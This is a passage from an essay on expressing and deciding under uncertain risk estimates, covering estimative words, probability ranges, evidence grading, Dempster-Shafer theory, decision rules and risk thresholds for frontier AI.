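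There are alternatives besides unaided judgement. Brown and Cox would replace DHS's formula with methods such as simulation, causal models and spreading defences across several targets, which they say would achieve far more at a fraction of the cost. These methods can avoid some of the formula's errors, but they also need assumptions about what an attacker wants and might find out, and their results can look just as precise as the formula's.

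## How to report the limits and decide within them

Analysts can discourage readers from trusting a risk estimate too much by showing how little evidence supports it. The simplest way is to use words instead of a number, as American intelligence agencies did in March 1951.

### Words alone

That month the agencies issued a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording. Their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, so they had approved the sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was likely.

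Kent and a colleague responded by fixing the odds for five phrases.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers to stop adding adjectives to it. Many colleagues resisted. According to Collins in *How likely is “likely”?*, one complained that Kent was turning them into "the biggest bookie shop".

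Surveys suggest that Kent's board was not unusual. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement in the intelligence world about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. In a survey that Collins describes, 90% of the answers for "real possibility" fell between 20% and 80%. Even "likely" ranged from 55% to 90%.

Kent's table would not solve the problem for rare disasters. Its lowest phrase covers risks from 2% to 12%, and it has no phrase for risks between zero and 2%, where most estimates of catastrophe lie. His rule for "possible" is more useful, because a plain statement that something could happen may still prompt people to prepare for it, even if nobody has any basis for odds.

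### Ranges, bands and sets of probabilities

In the three-step example, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year came to 3.9%. If the estimate for each step could be wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the range is about 1.2% to 12%. If the errors are fully correlated, it is 0.5% to 27%. Both ranges use the same inputs, so readers cannot interpret a range unless the analyst states the assumed correlation between errors.

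The wider range also overlaps three of the order-of-magnitude bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend: 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. An assessor who marked only the middle band, where the 3.9% falls, would be claiming more than the inputs support, so it would be better to mark all three.

A range can still hide an assumption about which of its values are more likely. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a system that failed because of one of three components. An expert puts a 30% chance on component A and knows nothing about B and C. A common convention splits the remaining 70% equally, giving B and C 35% each. B then looks more likely than A to have caused the failure, although nobody has any evidence about B.

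Using imprecise probabilities avoids this step. The analyst keeps every probability that fits the evidence, so B's chance can be anywhere from 0 to 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one exact opinion. The two-attack example used a small set of this kind, the uncertainty set that listed what the attacker might know.

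Many people seem to treat known and unknown odds differently. In a well-known problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red, so no single probability for blue explains both. A set of probabilities explains them, because the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to two thirds, and people may prefer bets whose odds they know. They may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has filled the urn to make them lose, which is a reasonable worry when the opponent is an attacker.

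The weakness of ranges and sets is that a wide enough one can never be wrong. Someone who answers every question with "between 0 and 100%" avoids mistakes but doesn't help anyone. A record of single probabilities is also easier to check than a record of ranges, so forecasters who give only ranges may find it harder to learn from their errors.

### Grading the evidence

Other methods keep the number and add a grade for the knowledge behind it. The risk analyst Terje Aven would rate that knowledge as strong or weak by asking whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there is enough relevant data, whether experts agree, and how well they understand what they are modelling. Aven, whom Lohn quotes, even argues that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and replaced with uncertainty.

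NUSAP, a scheme that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published in 1990, attaches five entries to a result: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the margin of error, and the assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is. For the pedigree, reviewers score how the number was produced, typically from 0 to 4, on criteria such as the quality of the data and the strength of the theory. In the three-step example, a long count of attempts might score 4 and a specialist's guess about the third step might score 1. Averaging the scores would hide the weak input, so the analyst should publish them separately.

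The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, uses two scales. One gives words fixed probabilities, as Kent wanted, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The other runs from "very low" to "very high" confidence, depending on the evidence and how well it agrees. An outcome can therefore be likely with only medium confidence. Readers new to the system can easily confuse the two scales, and the IPCC has no formula for combining the confidence levels of several steps in a chain.

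A grade also leaves unclear what the reader should do differently. Suppose two reports estimate similar risks at 2%, one with strong evidence and the other with weak evidence. Someone who must make a one-time choice of defence today and wants the lowest expected loss would choose the same defence in both cases. The grade matters if the decision can wait, if more research is possible, or if some options are easier to reverse than others. In those cases, weak evidence is a reason to keep options open.

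### Belief and plausibility

In a May 2026 brief, Lohn proposes replacing the single probability of an AI catastrophe with separate measures of the evidence for and against it. Lohn explains the measures with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll?

One side certainly has a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly do not, so up to four could, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap, 3/6, is ignorance. Giving a single probability requires an assumption about the unseen sides. A natural one is that they have stars as often as the sides you have seen, which gives 1/3, or 33%. If you instead assume that each unseen side is equally likely to be a star or a blank, the answer is 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 42%.

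Lohn applies the same idea to experts by dividing each opinion into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and plausibility is the sum of the first and third. Lohn calculates a single probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance. An expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that there will be none therefore gets the same probability, 25%, as one who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain that there will be none, and 99.6% ignorant. But the plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

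Lohn calculates that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study of AI risk could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had strong evidence against it and the concerned group had hardly any evidence either way. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these figures.

The method becomes harder to trust when analysts combine opinions. Lohn takes two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on how they assign the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for handling contradictions. Dempster's original rule multiplies the experts' figures for each pair of opinions, discards contradictory pairs, and scales up the rest to total 1. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance instead.

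| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 32% | 100% |
| "It will not happen" | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| "It will not happen" | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| "It will not happen", but the analyst thinks each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the experts as independent sources, each at least 80% certain that nothing will happen. Experts who have read the same papers are not independent, so Lohn suggests combining their estimates by logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that gives a result between the two.

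Sentz and Ferson retell the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, which came from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. A second doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The only diagnosis they share is the tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything else, 99.99% of the total, and gives the tumour a belief of 100%, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule is more cautious and assigns that 99.99% to ignorance, but it leaves the tumour with a belief of 0.01%, 100 times lower than either doctor gave it.

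Part of the trouble is that each doctor gave the other's diagnosis no chance, and if both were right about that, only the tumour would be left. If each doctor is instead 98.9% sure of the main diagnosis, gives the tumour 1%, and assigns 0.1% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the tumour 5.7%, and meningitis and concussion about 47% each. This is much more sensible, but a method that can lower the tumour's probability from 100% to 6% because of a tenth of a percentage point is dangerous to use on experts who strongly disagree.

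*On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) proposes a test for whether evidence can be combined. Some possible population of cases must fit both sources. The two doctors fail this test, since no group of patients can be 99% meningitis and 99% concussion. The test is so strict that two experts who give exact probabilities of 15% and 20%, and admit no ignorance, also fail it. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) defends Dempster's rule by modelling the evidence differently, so that Zadeh's restriction does not apply.

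Analysts can use the more practical half of Lohn's proposal without settling this dispute. After asking experts for a probability, they also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. They can publish the answers side by side without combining them. Lohn concedes that these answers are guesses too, and that people have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities.

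### The case for a single probability

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of confidence, think these alternatives leave open a question that anyone making a decision has to answer. Elga (2010) makes this argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* using two bets on the same claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
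| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Someone who takes both bets gains $5 whether or not it rains. Suppose a cautious person will say only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%, and judges each bet by its worst expected result. Bet A loses $5 on average if the chance of rain is 80%, and Bet B loses $7.50 on average if it is 10%. The cautious person therefore turns down both and misses the certain $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one bet, because A gains money on average when the chance of rain is below 60% and B does when it is above 40%.

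Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. A defender of ranges could bet using the midpoint, here 45%, but Elga replies that this gives up the reason for having a range, since the person then bets exactly like someone who is 45% sure. The midpoint also depends on the scale. Between 0.5% and 27%, it is about 14% on a linear scale and 3.7% on a logarithmic one.

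Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In Elga's example, the bettor knows that both bets are coming and could plan ahead. Once the bettor has accepted A, accepting B turns a possible loss into a certain gain, so even a very cautious person should take both. A government faces a similar problem when it assesses protective measures one at a time. It may reject each one and miss a combination that works whatever the true probability is.

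Elga's argument is about perfectly rational people, so it does not show that a real analyst's 3.9% deserves trust. It is still a good reason to publish a best estimate along with the range. Without a best estimate, readers who have to set a budget will work out their own, probably with less thought.

### A model report

A poor report on the three-step attack would say that the risk is 3.9% a year. A better one might look like this (the sources for the inputs are invented).

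| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay $2.5 million a year for a system that halves the chance that an attack succeeds |
| Result | 0.5% to 27% chance a year of at least one successful attack, by the listed route only; best estimate 3.9% |
| Meaning of the range | Each step's probability could be half or double the estimate, with all three errors in the same direction |
| Attempts: 2 a year | Measured: 20 recorded attempts in ten years |
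| First step: 0.2 | Modelled: calculated from tests on a similar target |
| Second step: 0.25 | Judged: six specialists |
| Third step: 0.4, given success so far | Judged: the same six specialists |
| Other routes | Not included; a quarter of successful attacks in a similar industry used unlisted routes |
| Expires | 30 June 2027 |
| Void before then if | The defences change; anyone finds a new route; an attack succeeds; attackers make six or more attempts in a year; or a new AI system passes the test for any of the three steps |

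An input is "measured" if someone counted the thing itself, "modelled" if someone calculated it from something related, and "judged" if it is an opinion. Two of the four inputs come from the same six people, as the labels show, so the report uses the range for fully correlated errors.

Even the measured input is uncertain. For a count of 20 attempts in ten years, standard methods give a range of about 1.2 to 3.1 attempts a year, and including that range would widen the result to between 0.3% and 39%. The count also misses any attempts that nobody noticed.

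The entry on other routes gives readers a rough idea of how much risk the listed routes leave out. If a quarter of successful attacks here also come by unlisted routes, the best estimate rises from 3.9% to 5.2%. Without records from a similar industry, the analyst should write that nobody has estimated the risk from unlisted routes.

The expiry date is a judgement about how quickly the inputs go out of date, so a report on an attack that uses AI needs an earlier expiry date than a report on a dam. The trigger is six attempts in a year because, if attackers average two a year, six or more should happen in only about one year in 60. A year with six attempts therefore probably means that the average has risen.

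Most of these entries follow principles that the National Academies set out in 2024 for analysing nuclear risks. Analysts should begin with the decision, show how events depend on one another, include a time horizon, and make their assumptions clear enough for outsiders to check. The committee also warned against adding so much detail to a scenario that its probability becomes tiny. A public version of the report might have to omit the figures for each step, because they would show an attacker where the defences are weakest.

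### Decisions that do not need one number

The defender still has to decide whether to buy the system. It is worth buying if an attempt has more than a 2.5% chance of success, a threshold that falls within the report's range of 0.25% to 16%. If each success causes $100 million of harm, the expected yearly cost, including the price of the system, is as follows.

| | Chance of success 0.25% | Chance of success 2% | Chance of success 16% |
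|---|---|---|---|
| Do not buy | $0.5 million | $4 million | $32 million |
| Buy | $2.75 million | $4.5 million | $18.5 million |

Under Brown and Cox's rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, the defender would buy the system, because $18.5 million is less than $32 million. The rule protects against the worst case without requiring anyone to decide how likely it is.

The drawback of this rule is that it is too cautious. If the best estimate is right, the defender loses $0.5 million a year by buying. The rule would also justify paying up to $16 million a year for a system that, on the best estimate, saves $2 million. That limit can rise without any evidence of greater danger. If the specialists became less sure, and allowed each step to be wrong by a factor of three instead of two, the defender would pay up to $45 million (with the third step's probability capped at 100%).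 Anyone who wants a larger security budget therefore has a reason to widen the range.

A milder rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in hindsight. Regret could reach $13.5 million without the $2.5 million system and $2.25 million with it, so this rule also favours buying, but only up to a price of about $8.1 million, half the limit under the first rule. It still depends on both ends of the range, which are often the least certain figures in the report.

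A simpler approach is to add a safety margin. If competent teams' estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of ten, a regulator with a limit of 1% could approve only systems with an estimated risk below 0.1%. The regulator would then reject a system whose risk was correctly estimated at 0.2%, one-fifth of the limit. The margin also gives little protection if the analysts have missed a scenario whose risk is much larger than their whole estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to leave an "ample buffer" for unforeseen risks from AI, but the known risks don't determine how large that buffer should be.

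Most AI companies already use capability triggers, which have the advantage that a test can settle whether a system has reached them. Nobody has to estimate how many criminals will try the dangerous task or how much damage they will do. But a system may pass the test and still be of little help to a novice in a real laboratory, in which case the company restricts a useful product unnecessarily. A system may also fail because the testers did not bring out its full ability, and then the safeguards come too late. A trigger is therefore useful only to the extent that the test predicts harm, which someone has to estimate when choosing the trigger.

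Layered safeguards reduce the harm from an attack whatever its probability. Suppose a company checks its customers, filters its AI system's answers and monitors how people use it, and each layer stops 90% of harmful uses. If the layers fail independently, only one harmful use in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one harmful use in 100 relies on a trick that defeats every layer, about 11 in 1,000 get through. The company also has to pay for every layer, and if each one wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests, the three together block nearly 6%.

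A company can combine these methods, using a trigger to decide when to add layers and a margin to set the trigger early. But if it also plans for the worst case at every stage, its caution multiplies much as errors do.

### Numerical limits on AI risk

Regulators in older industries often set a limit on the risk itself. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Because the two limits are so far apart, an estimate would have to be more than 100 times too low to make an unacceptable risk look broadly acceptable. With only one limit, a small error can change the decision when the risk is close to it.

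*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI companies should have limits on risk. A threshold might state, for example, that a new system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points. Thresholds are attractive mainly because they address what people care about. They also make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how profitable the product would be, and they let the company replace a safeguard with a better one as long as the risk stays below the limit.

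The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably enough. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Setting one requires a value judgment about how much harm to accept in return for the benefits of a general-purpose technology, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to make it.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a system. Risk estimates can also inform those decisions directly, as one consideration among several, and should count for more if they become more reliable. The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger, so they would use it only as a first filter for systems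 that need closer attention.

The three-step example shows how a limit on risk could become a limit on capability. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 5% chance a year of a successful attack. With two attempts a year, and chances of success of 0.25 and 0.4 at the other two steps, the chance of success at the first step can rise from 0.2 to about 0.26 before the risk passes the limit. The company would then need a test to show whether its new AI system could raise that chance above 0.26.

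Errors in the other inputs carry over into that trigger. If the third step's probability is really 0.5, the trigger should be about 0.21. If the second step's is also 0.35 instead of 0.25, the trigger should be about 0.15, and the risk already exceeds the limit without the new system. Even so, setting a trigger in advance seems a better use of an uncertain estimate than calculating the risk just before each release. Reviewers can examine the model before anyone knows whether a particular product will pass, and the company can set the trigger lower to allow for error.

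Practice since 2024 has followed only part of this advice. Companies have capability thresholds, but they rarely state what level of risk those thresholds are meant to achieve, so outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is too high. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also puts capabilities first. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers by what a model can do and must allow a safety margin. They may also add estimates of the risk.

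SaferAI's models supply some of what was missing. But the ransomware estimates from its human panel and its language model sometimes differed so much that a company could stay within a numerical limit using one set and exceed it using the other.
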